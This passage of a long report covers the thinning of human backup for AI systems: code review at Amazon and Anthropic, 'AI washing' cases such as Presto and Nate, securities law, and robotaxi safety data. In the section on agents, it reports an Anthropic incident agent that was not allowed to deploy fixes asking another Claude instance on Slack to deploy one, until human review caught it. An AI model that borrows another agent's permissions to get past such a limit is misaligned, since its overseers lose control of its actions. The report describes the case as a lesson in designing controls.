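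Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. On 11 March, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, in its second public rebuttal of the Financial Times in three weeks. It also said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

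The two accounts are hard to fully reconcile. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or managers may have seen it as local guidance. Amazon described the meeting as routine, but Fortune (2026) notes that this contrasts with internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote that a run of the most severe kind of incident needed immediate attention. Still, Amazon's denial is specific, and the briefing note shows only what some managers believed before the review was complete.

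If Amazon's explanation is correct, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the engineer, not the agent, made the change. Amazon said its systems had let the engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have, so the missing check was a limit on how much damage one action could do. Amazon fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. The fix to the systems probably matters more, because guidance helps only if engineers follow it.

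A sign-off rule can also create a bottleneck. Suppose a senior engineer must approve the work of five juniors, who each submit four AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, reading them takes five hours a day. If the juniors double their output, reading takes ten hours, and the senior engineer has to delay some changes or skim them.

### An agent that asked another agent

Anthropic came close to a similar failure. When an alert goes off in its live systems, an AI agent studies the records, finds the cause and sometimes writes a fix. Anthropic did not let this agent deploy fixes itself. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude instance on Slack to deploy the fix. Clinton reports that a required human review caught the attempt.

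The incident agent's own permissions were correct, but Anthropic had not considered that the agent could use another agent's permissions. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what agents can access and do, rather than base those limits on "what we believe a model can do". Lemkin's database was unprotected for much the same reason, since the only limit was an instruction to the agent.

The near miss also shows that human review can work with very few people if they work at a point the agent can't bypass. One reviewer at that point was more useful than extra engineers reading code elsewhere in the company would have been.

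### Do agents write worse code?

The workforce study compares 192 Anthropic engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. After adopting agents, engineers added much more code. The Korean summary reports no difference between agent-written and human-written code in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it.

This is encouraging, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Engineers chose when to adopt agents, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, so adopters may have differed from other engineers in skill or type of work. Also, a fault leads to a reversal only if engineers notice it, so if they read agents' code less closely, more faults could survive without raising the rate of reversals.

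Even if the quality of each line stays the same, more code can cause more failures. Software engineers at Anthropic made about five times as many commits, or saved changes, in August as in the previous December. If one in 1,000 commits causes an incident, a fivefold increase in commits causes five times as many incidents. An organisation whose output grows this quickly needs better code or better checks to keep the number of failures from rising.

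### Can machines do the checking?

Human review was never as thorough as software process diagrams suggest. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the announcement of its automated reviewer, says that review had become a bottleneck and that many pull requests got only a skim. In tests by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the hidden faults, even in short tasks. An automated reviewer can read every line without getting tired.

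At Anthropic, several agents review every pull request, each looking for a narrow class of problem. After the company introduced the system, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. daily.dev reports that the system found problems in 84% of large pull requests, with an average of 7.5 each, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, roughly the same as 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 to $100 an hour.

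These figures show that the reviewer rarely raises a false alarm, but not how many faults it misses. Clinton offers better evidence on that. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that its current automated checks would have caught about a third. All of those bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, so catching a third is an improvement. But two-thirds would still have got through, and the share missed could be higher for new bugs, because the review agents can consult a memory of past incidents.

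The support software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Clinton reports that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Downtime per deployment therefore fell by about two-thirds. Intercom presumably automated the simplest approvals, and it may have made other improvements at the same time, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that any loss of human review makes software less reliable.

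The main technical doubt is whether several AI reviewers make independent mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults, only 2.7% get past all three when their errors are independent, but the full 30% do when they share the same blind spot. Clinton writes that Anthropic's narrow reviewers do not share biases and blind spots. Different instructions and separate memories should reduce the overlap, but Claude reviewers checking code that Claude wrote may still share more blind spots than Clinton suggests.

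Anthropic therefore still has people check the work at particular points. It sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases still need strict human approval. New AI reviewers at first only post comments for a person to approve, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. People also audit a sample of the changes that agents approve, weighted towards riskier ones.

Auditing a sample is a good way to measure how often the reviewers fail, but a poor way to stop a particular failure. Suppose ten of 10,000 automated approvals contain a serious fault. A random 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all ten, even if the auditors never make a mistake. Weighting the sample towards risky changes improves the odds only if Anthropic can tell which changes are risky.

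Outsiders have had some chance to check these arrangements. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR agreed that misaligned Anthropic models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR also wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that examples withheld from the public made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

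Anthropic will also need people who can do this work in ten years. Like new support agents who see only hard cases, junior engineers lose the simple tasks they would have learned on. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, while hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment. Anthropic can recruit experienced engineers who learned elsewhere, but if other software companies hire the same way, there will be fewer of them.

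## What happens when companies hide the humans from investors?

Robotaxi operators and Klarna told investors that people worked behind their AI, even when they would not say how often those people stepped in. Presto Automation, an American company that sells technology to restaurants, claimed that its product had eliminated the need for people to take orders, while workers in the Philippines and India were entering them. Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for false or misleading claims about a company's AI, after "greenwashing", which refers to exaggerated environmental claims.

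### Presto's 95%

Presto Voice takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In 2022 and 2023, Presto told investors in five registration statements, which companies file before selling securities to the public, that the product "eliminat[es] human order taking". *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), quotes this claim.

In the first version of Presto's own system, software turned the customer's speech into text, and a remote agent read the text and entered the order. The software then spoke a confirmation to the customer. This version could not process any order without an agent. A better version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, completed some orders alone, but agents still entered about 70% of all orders.

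Presto also told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but that figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If remote agents entered 100 orders and restaurant staff helped with five of them, Presto's measure would give 95%, even though the software completed none of the orders alone. The containment rate in customer service is also misleading, but the software did at least handle the chats counted as contained.

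Some Presto executives saw the problem at the time. In January 2023, one objected that the company was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the shares had understood the rates to account for any human intervention. In August 2023, the company still claimed to take more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. Presto explained the human agents' role in its filings that autumn, after learning that the SEC was investigating.

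The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, taking into account the company's poor finances, its cooperation and its corrections. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Investors had put about $65 million into two share offerings while Presto was making the false statements. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares in August 2024.

Presto hid its human workers, but it had enough of them. In January 2022, an executive wrote that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans" and that Presto would switch to its own system only when it had "nailed" the human part.

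After the disclosure, the company's new chief executive, Lefevre, wanted less human involvement. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Lefevre argued that agents stepped in too often, which kept the AI from learning to handle unusual orders. Letting the AI make mistakes is a reasonable way to train it, since the worst result is usually a wrong order. But it means that exposing hidden workers does not guarantee that a company will keep them.

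### Nate's automation rate

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million between 2019 and 2021. In April 2025, the SEC (2025) sued Saniger for fraud, and federal prosecutors in New York brought criminal charges. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so the right-hand column of the table contains allegations.

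| What Saniger told investors | What the SEC alleges |
|---|---|
| Automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% on the most used sites (February 2020) | People completed virtually every order |
| An order took 10 seconds on average (first funding round) | Manual orders took much longer |
| Neural networks bought goods on websites as consumers do (2021 pitch) | An employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero" in June 2021 |

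Saniger sold $3 million of personal shares in the same month as that employee's message.

The workers were hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the figures a "trade secret". Robotaxi companies give the same reason for withholding their intervention rates, so the phrase alone doesn't prove fraud. The allegations are serious because prosecutors also say Saniger gave investors a specific figure that the dashboard contradicted.

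Investors tried to check the automation. An employee of one fund made a test purchase that Saniger had arranged and asked how often a human had to get involved. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, whose orders staff promptly completed by hand.

In June 2022, the news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a client note from the law firm that had investigated Cruise, calls Saniger's case the first about AI disclosure to head for trial instead of settling. As of June 2026, the criminal case was still at an early stage, with pretrial motions due in September and a court conference set for 5 November.

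### Just Walk Out and Builder.ai

The evidence is less clear in two other cases. Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to record what shoppers take from a store, then charges them after they leave. The Information reported that more than 1,000 remote workers, many of them in India, labelled video and reviewed purchases. In mid-2022, the system needed about 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20 to 50, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a summary of the report.

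Amazon disputes this account. It told Retail Dive that the workers mainly labelled images to improve the software but might also check "a small minority of shopping visits" when the system was unsure. It told Scientific American that it had "far fewer" people labelling shopping data than the press had reported, but could not disclose numbers. Amazon also called reports of reviewers "watching from afar" untrue, according to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*.

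Both accounts could be partly right. The Information's figure was for 2022, while Amazon replied in 2024 that reviews had fallen over the past year. One visit might also produce several reviews, so 700 reviews could cover fewer than 700 sales. Amazon could settle the question by publishing the share of visits that a person checks. Without that figure, the public evidence shows that people reviewed some purchases, but not that Amazon deceived investors about it.

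Builder.ai, a London start-up once valued at $1.5 billion, sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. When the company collapsed in May 2025, many news outlets reported that Natasha was 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, which corrects its author's earlier report, traces the story to a social media post. Former employees told the newsletter that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of commercial language models.

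Builder.ai did use between 500 and 1,000 outside developers, but it sold their work as a service, and its 2021 marketing mentioned a "network of geeks" who built the apps. The former employees have an interest in defending their work, but their account is more plausible than the rumour of hidden programmers, because language models in 2024 could already write code much faster than a person could type it.

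The evidence of trouble in Builder.ai's accounts is stronger. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. According to Combs (2025), prosecutors in Manhattan subpoenaed some current and former staff days before the company declared insolvency. Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings* reports an allegation that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, billed each other for similar sums to inflate sales, which VerSe denies. None of this proves a crime or concerns hidden workers. Indian authorities filed a criminal complaint against the founder in April 2026, but it concerns money from a defunct electronics manufacturer, according to Crosby's (2026) *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds*.

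### When a claim about AI breaks the law

US securities law has no special test for AI. A company breaks the general rules if it makes a false or misleading statement about something material in connection with a sale of securities. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A half-truth can break these rules. Presto's 95% figure was roughly accurate for restaurant staff at some locations, but it misled investors who did not know about the remote agents.

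The main antifraud rule, which the SEC has used against Saniger, also requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Under another provision, the SEC can bring a case for negligence alone, as it did against Presto, which had no established process for checking its filings.

Companies often defend a claim by calling it "puffery", meaning praise too vague for an investor to rely on. "Our AI is revolutionary" might qualify, but "our AI takes orders without people" probably would not. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a Delaware court refused to treat AI claims as puffery when a company had presented its AI as a working product to attract investment.

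Forecasts have much stronger protection. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements by listed companies. To use it, a company identifies a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Tesla's January earnings call opened with a disclaimer for this purpose. Even without good warnings, shareholders lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

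| Hypothetical statement | What shareholders must show about it |
|---|---|
| "Our cars run without monitors today" | It was false, and the speaker knew this or was reckless |
| "Our cars will run without monitors next year" | The warnings were inadequate, and the speaker knew the forecast was false |
| "We are on track to remove the monitors next year" | Often disputed, because it mixes a forecast with a claim about present progress |

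The safe harbour applies to private lawsuits but not to cases brought by the SEC, and it does not cover initial public offerings or start-ups like Nate that do not file public reports. A warning that something might go wrong also gives little protection if it already has.

A missed forecast is hard to punish even without this protection, because it shows only that the speaker was wrong. Anyone with Presto's records could have counted the orders people entered in a given week, but to prove that an executive never believed a deadline, shareholders need evidence of what the executive knew at the time. That evidence is usually in internal messages, which the 1995 Act generally prevents shareholders from demanding until a judge has decided their complaint is strong enough to proceed.

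Most of the cases Quinn Emanuel surveys concern claims about the present. Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, paid $125 million to settle charges over its founder's statements, including a video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. The former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, went to prison after fabricating results for its AI product. Prosecutors have also charged AI company executives with misleading investors about ordinary finances, in a case described in Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

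The law therefore makes it much safer for a company to promise that its human backup will soon be gone than to claim that it already is. The law also doesn't prevent a company from keeping very few people as backup, as long as it describes the arrangement honestly. A robotaxi company that dismissed its last remote assistant and announced it would not have misled investors.

### Shareholder suits over automated driving

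A federal judge applied these rules in September 2024 when dismissing *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a class action that shareholders filed in California in 2023. The shareholders argued that Musk and the company had exaggerated what Tesla's driver-assistance software could do, how safe it was, and how soon the cars would drive themselves. The judge treated some of the statements as protected forecasts and found that the shareholders had not adequately shown the rest to be knowingly false, but allowed them to amend their complaint.

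Another group sued Tesla in Texas in August 2025, weeks after the robotaxi service opened in Austin. Videos had shown the cars speeding and entering the wrong lane, and Tesla's shares had fallen. The suit alleged that the company hid the technology's risks while promoting the launch.

Investors in TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, recovered much more. In April 2022, one of its trucks, with a safety driver on board, swerved across a motorway in Arizona and hit a barrier. TuSimple blamed human error. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had overstated the safety of its trucks and concealed its dealings with a related business. In 2024, TuSimple agreed to pay $189 million without admitting wrongdoing. Because the settlement covered both sets of claims, it is unclear how much of the money was for the safety claims.

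In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about its October 2023 crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report left out that the Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian. The fine was tiny compared with the revenue General Motors had forecast for Cruise, but the report was far easier to disprove than the forecast because it described a past event.

### Does hiding people make a system less safe?

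The hidden workers at Presto and Nate did the job itself rather than just standing by in case the software failed. But secrecy could cause similar problems for people who step in when an AI system fails or who correct its mistakes.

A buyer or regulator who does not know about the staff cannot ask how long shifts are or how many systems each person covers. Testing the product may not reveal staffing problems either. Nate allegedly kept a VIP list that gave investors who tried the app unusually good human support. If a robotaxi company assigned a dedicated remote assistant to an inspector's car, the inspector would learn little about an ordinary night when each assistant covers 43 cars.

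Secrecy can also keep a company's managers from planning for the hidden staff's limits. Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other employees, so most of those employees could not have known how heavily the app depended on its call centre. In October 2021, a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of purchases. Saniger then had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life.

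The sequence fits the argument, but the secrecy may not have caused the poor planning. Companies with nothing to hide also fail to prepare a second site, and Commonwealth Bank misjudged its call volumes even though it hadn't hidden its staff.

Buyers may make the most dangerous mistake by removing their own checks. Imagine 400 restaurants whose ordering software relies on one shared centre, where 100 agents receive 80 orders a minute and spend a minute on each. The restaurants believe the software works alone, so none keeps an employee ready to take orders. If a storm sends half the agents home, the backlog grows by 30 orders a minute. After an hour, a new customer at any of the 400 restaurants would wait 36 minutes. A restaurant that knew about the centre could have kept an employee ready.

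This danger remains hypothetical. The SEC's order against Presto concerns what investors heard, and the restaurants may have known more than investors did. The order doesn't describe any injuries or any restaurant that cut its own staff because it believed the claim. In the Nate case, the alleged losses fell on investors, and a shopper whose order failed could buy the item elsewhere.

Hidden workers may make a product safer while they remain. Presto's agents handled every order in the original system, which is more human attention than most openly supervised AI gets. The risk rises if the company later removes the workers to match what it has told investors, or if a buyer mistakes results that people achieved for evidence that the software can work alone. The Presto and Nate records document the misleading results but no resulting accident.

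## Does the investor narrative cause the thin backup?

The case histories contain many promises of full automation and several examples of thin backup, but almost no document connects a particular promise to a particular cut in backup staff. If such promises cause thin backup, we would expect companies to cut these staff on dates that matter to investors, whether or not the software has improved, and to keep cutting after the savings have become small.

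The timing of two steps in Tesla's expansion seems to fit the investor explanation, but slight delays could also explain it. Tesla gave its first paid rides without a safety monitor in the week before its January 2026 earnings call. In July, the day before another call, it announced that it had reached Tampa and Orlando, after several analysts had written about its slow expansion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. An event equally likely to happen in any week of a quarter has a one in 13 chance of falling in the week before the call. But Tesla had promised both steps by the end of a quarter, and these calls came three or four weeks later, so a slightly late launch would have fallen just before a call whatever the reason for the delay.

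### Rival explanations

Ordinary cost-cutting would make companies cut most where the wage bill is large, with or without outside investors. Klarna fits this explanation because it saved more on support than it made in profit. So does Commonwealth Bank, where 45 salaries were too few for investors to notice. Uber does not, because the second operator's wages were trivial compared with its losses.

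If competition were the cause, companies would cut human backup when a rival was ahead, and more to save time than money. Uber was well behind Waymo when it halved its crews, and Anthropic, which can afford more reviewers, has reason to fear that slow review would let rivals overtake it. Competition can also end a service, as it helped to do at Cruise. The effects of competition are hard to separate from those of the investor narrative, because investors fund the competing companies and move their money to whichever seems to be ahead.

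Managers who sincerely trusted their software would remove people after good test results, say the same things in private as in public, and bring people back if the results got worse. Waymo's decision to send fewer confirmation requests fits this pattern, since its cars had just crossed 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. Sincere trust does not explain Presto's case, because one of its executives had written that the AI was doing none of the work. It also does not easily explain Uber's plan to launch within the year, when its cars still needed help so often. Even sincere trust may come partly from investors, who tend to fund optimists, and an executive who repeats a forecast every quarter may come to believe it.

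If regulation caused the thin backup, staffing would differ between states and change when rules change. Cruise put people back at the wheel after California suspended its permits, which is consistent with this explanation. But no federal standard sets the number of remote agents. That allows companies to run a thin backup but doesn't explain why they would want one.

A staff shortage would show up as unfilled vacancies, overtime and delayed launches. Pony.ai's long training period makes a shortage plausible there. No software company could quickly hire enough experienced engineers to read 45 times as much code. Commonwealth Bank needed overtime, but only after deciding that it had 45 more employees than necessary.

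Cost therefore best explains the cuts in customer service, and speed best explains those at Uber and in code review. The influence of the investor narrative would be easiest to identify where a cut saves little money and no rival is close. Dismissing the last few remote agents of a robotaxi fleet would be such a case, but none of these operators has done so.

### Straining to meet a target

The nearest measurements of financial pressure come from ordinary workplaces and airlines, where researchers have enough accidents to count. Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury records with how close each company came to analysts' profit forecasts in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. Companies that only just reach a forecast probably include many that strained to get there. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing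 the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

Caskey and Ozel report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts. At a factory with four injuries a year, that would mean one extra injury about every two years. Among these companies, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees produced more. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts.

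A deadline for removing safety monitors resembles a profit forecast, because investors can see at once whether the company has met it. Remote support also resembles the spending that managers trimmed, since a company can reduce it for a few months before anything goes wrong. The effect could be even stronger on the road, because a pedestrian can't pressure a robotaxi company the way injured employees can pressure their employer, by leaving or demanding higher pay. But thousands of companies face profit forecasts every quarter, and only a handful have told investors when they will remove their human backup. Tesla has set the most such dates and missed most of them.

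Airlines show a similar pattern. Madsen studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the company's goal. Each 10% deviation from the goal, up or down, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines far below their goal presumably have less money for safety, so their lower risk suggests that being close to a target can itself make accidents more likely.

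### Too little money, or too much demand

Other studies do link a shortage of money to worse safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used 43,721 yearly injury records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22% of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. Injuries had no such relation to later debt, which makes it less likely that they were causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still caution against treating this result as strong evidence of causation.

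They therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans happened to fall due had trouble replacing them.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less cash to spend on their other businesses.

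In each of three unrelated settings, the researchers compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil comparison includes only 19 affected companies, but another cause would have to produce the same result in all three settings.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found a comparable effect among 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986. After accounting for flight length, experience and other conditions, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents per departure the following year (3.17 per million instead of 3.42). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 15% fewer accidents to no change. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so differences in management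 quality between airlines are unlikely to explain all of it. It was strongest at small airlines. Large airlines showed no clear effect, perhaps because regulators watched the large ones more closely.

These findings apply best to small AI companies that are short of cash, such as Presto, and less to Waymo or Anthropic, which have plenty of money. A rich company may still neglect safety because it is busy. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of cash and busyness in US metal mines. When metal prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because each hour spent on safety cost the mine more in lost production. When a mine received extra cash without a rise in the value of its output, injuries fell.

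A mine during a price boom is probably the closer parallel for the leading AI companies, because pausing work means giving up more. Engineers who spend an afternoon reading code give up more output than they did in 2024, and a company loses more by keeping a robotaxi idle when investors are counting the cities it serves. More funding would not fix the thin backup unless the company also slowed down.

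### Does the kind of investor matter?

Lenders can harm safety by pressing companies to cut costs. They gain more say in how a company is run when it breaks the terms of its loans, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) attributes worse safety for ordinary employees at such companies to the resulting pressure. Stock market ownership can have a similar effect. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in US coal mines deteriorated under publicly listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. This trade-off between safety and productivity was concentrated where shareholders probably found it hardest to see what managers were doing, as Stein's model of short-sighted managers would predict.

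Private equity firms offer a severe test, since they buy companies with borrowed money and often cut jobs. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared 13,452 workplaces at 244 listed companies bought by such firms with similar workplaces under other owners. Injuries per employee were 11.1% to 15.0% lower in the four years after a buyout than in the four years before. Safety inspectors also found fewer violations, so better safety is a more likely explanation than a change in how companies reported injuries.

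The buyouts improved safety partly because of how the new owners managed the companies. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that their companies had concentrated on core operations and monitored them more closely. Jobs were lost mostly at workplaces where injuries were already rare, which suggests that the new owners cut office staff and kept the people who did dangerous work. A robotaxi company could do the same by cutting its marketing department and keeping its remote agents.

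Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout, which may mean that leaving the stock market freed managers from short-term pressure. Cohn and colleagues call any such conclusion speculative. By contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies with more analysts and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls. Analysts have asked Tesla about both safety and growth. In 2025, one asked for the number of safety-critical interventions, and a year later another asked why the fleet was still so small.

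Together, these studies make it plausible that investor pressure weakens human backup, but they do not support the claim that it always does. They also measure injuries to employees, which American employers must record, whereas nobody keeps a comparable record of stranded passengers or customers who gave up.

### Can fewer people be safer?

People also cause accidents when they drive drunk, tired or distracted by their phones, and a remote worker can send a car the wrong way. Miller (2026) argues in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that waiting for cars that can handle every unusual situation would mean waiting forever, while human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. A company that delays its launch to hire more agents may therefore do more harm than good.

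Waymo has the best evidence for this argument. The table compares Waymo's own figures with a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded non-profit.

| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any that a reasonable person would report to the police |
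| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compares them with police records from the same areas. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had. Waymo employees did the analysis, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public.

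Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the IIHS dealt with unreported crashes differently in *Rise of the machines*. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, read the descriptions of the remaining 977 incidents, and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest. Only 64 driverless Waymo crashes qualified. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

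Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results cover different crashes over different periods. Waymo also weights its comparison by district, which probably improves its result in a city where its cars spend much of their time on crowded streets.

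Both comparisons leave out freeways, which account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This matters because Waymo has recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk and half-asleep drivers. Waymo has still driven too few miles to compare deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance.

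Empty cars make the injury figures look better because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, though, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common.

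Empty miles matter more for the argument about delay. At Waymo's rates, its cars have about 31 fewer injury crashes per 10 million miles than human drivers. If half of those miles are empty and the rest replace trips in private cars, the robotaxis would have about seven injury crashes and the private cars would have had 19, so the reduction falls to 12. Delaying 10 million robotaxi miles would then be worthwhile only if the extra backup prevented at least 12 injury crashes over its lifetime.

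The benefit of automation is also large compared with the effects of financial pressure. If pressure from investors made Waymo's crashes 12% more common, the rate in the IIHS study would still be 64% below that of human drivers. But the 12% figure comes from everyday injuries, and a thin backup is dangerous mostly on the rare days when hundreds of cars need help at once.

Like Tesla's safety report, Waymo's figures cover the cars together with their remote staff. They therefore support removing the driver but not removing the remote agents. Waymo itself calls those agents part of the reason it could expand safely. The figures also leave out cars that block a road without hitting anything.

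### When caution pays

Investors lose money when a company's safety fails badly. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programmes. Smaller failures may also cost shareholders money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate, though other differences between companies could explain part of the gap. After private equity buyouts, companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable outcome for the owners.

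Tesla's executives were cautious on the July 2026 earnings call. A year earlier, Musk had predicted growth at a "hyper-exponential rate". Now Taneja, the finance chief, wanted to solve problems "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before expanding much further. Another executive, Lars Moravy, said Tesla was going city by city to meet each one's rules.

Investors had not asked for this caution. Barclays analysts had written that month that many investors saw Tesla as "somewhat 'slow'", and Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked why it had dozens of vehicles instead of hundreds. The shares had already fallen nearly 17% that year. Tesla's managers accepted investors' disappointment, at least for a while, which counts against the view that a company must reduce its human backup once it has made a promise.

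Tesla also reported progress without serving the hardest streets. In January it told investors that it would reach seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June, and by the July call it had reached five. In four of them, the service kept to less busy districts away from the centre. Reuters reporters who tried the service in Dallas and Houston waited a long time and sometimes found no cars. A small service area needs less human backup than a large one, which investors will miss if they count cities.

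A change in an executive's tone is weak evidence that the system's design has changed. Less than five months after the July call, Musk was promising unsupervised driving worldwide in 2027. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive regretted the focus on cost, but the assistant's share of chats stayed the same.

### Weak points in the evidence

Accidents bring companies to public attention, so the known cases exaggerate how often thin backup leads to harm. Journalists may also prefer failures that contradict a bold promise. For example, suppose 50 AI companies promise investors full automation, 50 don't, and five companies in each group have a serious failure. If journalists report three of the failures in the first group and one in the second, three-quarters of the reported failures will involve the promise, even though it had no effect on the failure rate.

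Secrecy biases the evidence in the other direction, because the public seldom learns about a thin backup before it fails. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for the IIHS to calculate a crash rate, and a company with a worse record has less reason to publish its figures.

Public statements are weak evidence of motives. Uber's stated reason for removing the second operator was probably true and may also have been convenient. Even Musk's frank remark about the Cybercab's cost per mile doesn't show that investors were the reason for the design.

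Complete crash data would not settle the question either. If investor pressure raised Waymo's injury crashes by 12%, the size of the increase in Caskey and Ozel's study, a researcher would need a lot of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% threshold. The data would have to include about 1,150 injury crashes from a period without the pressure, and an equal mileage with it. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each period would have to cover about 1.7 billion miles, more than six times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026.

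### Records and experiments that would help

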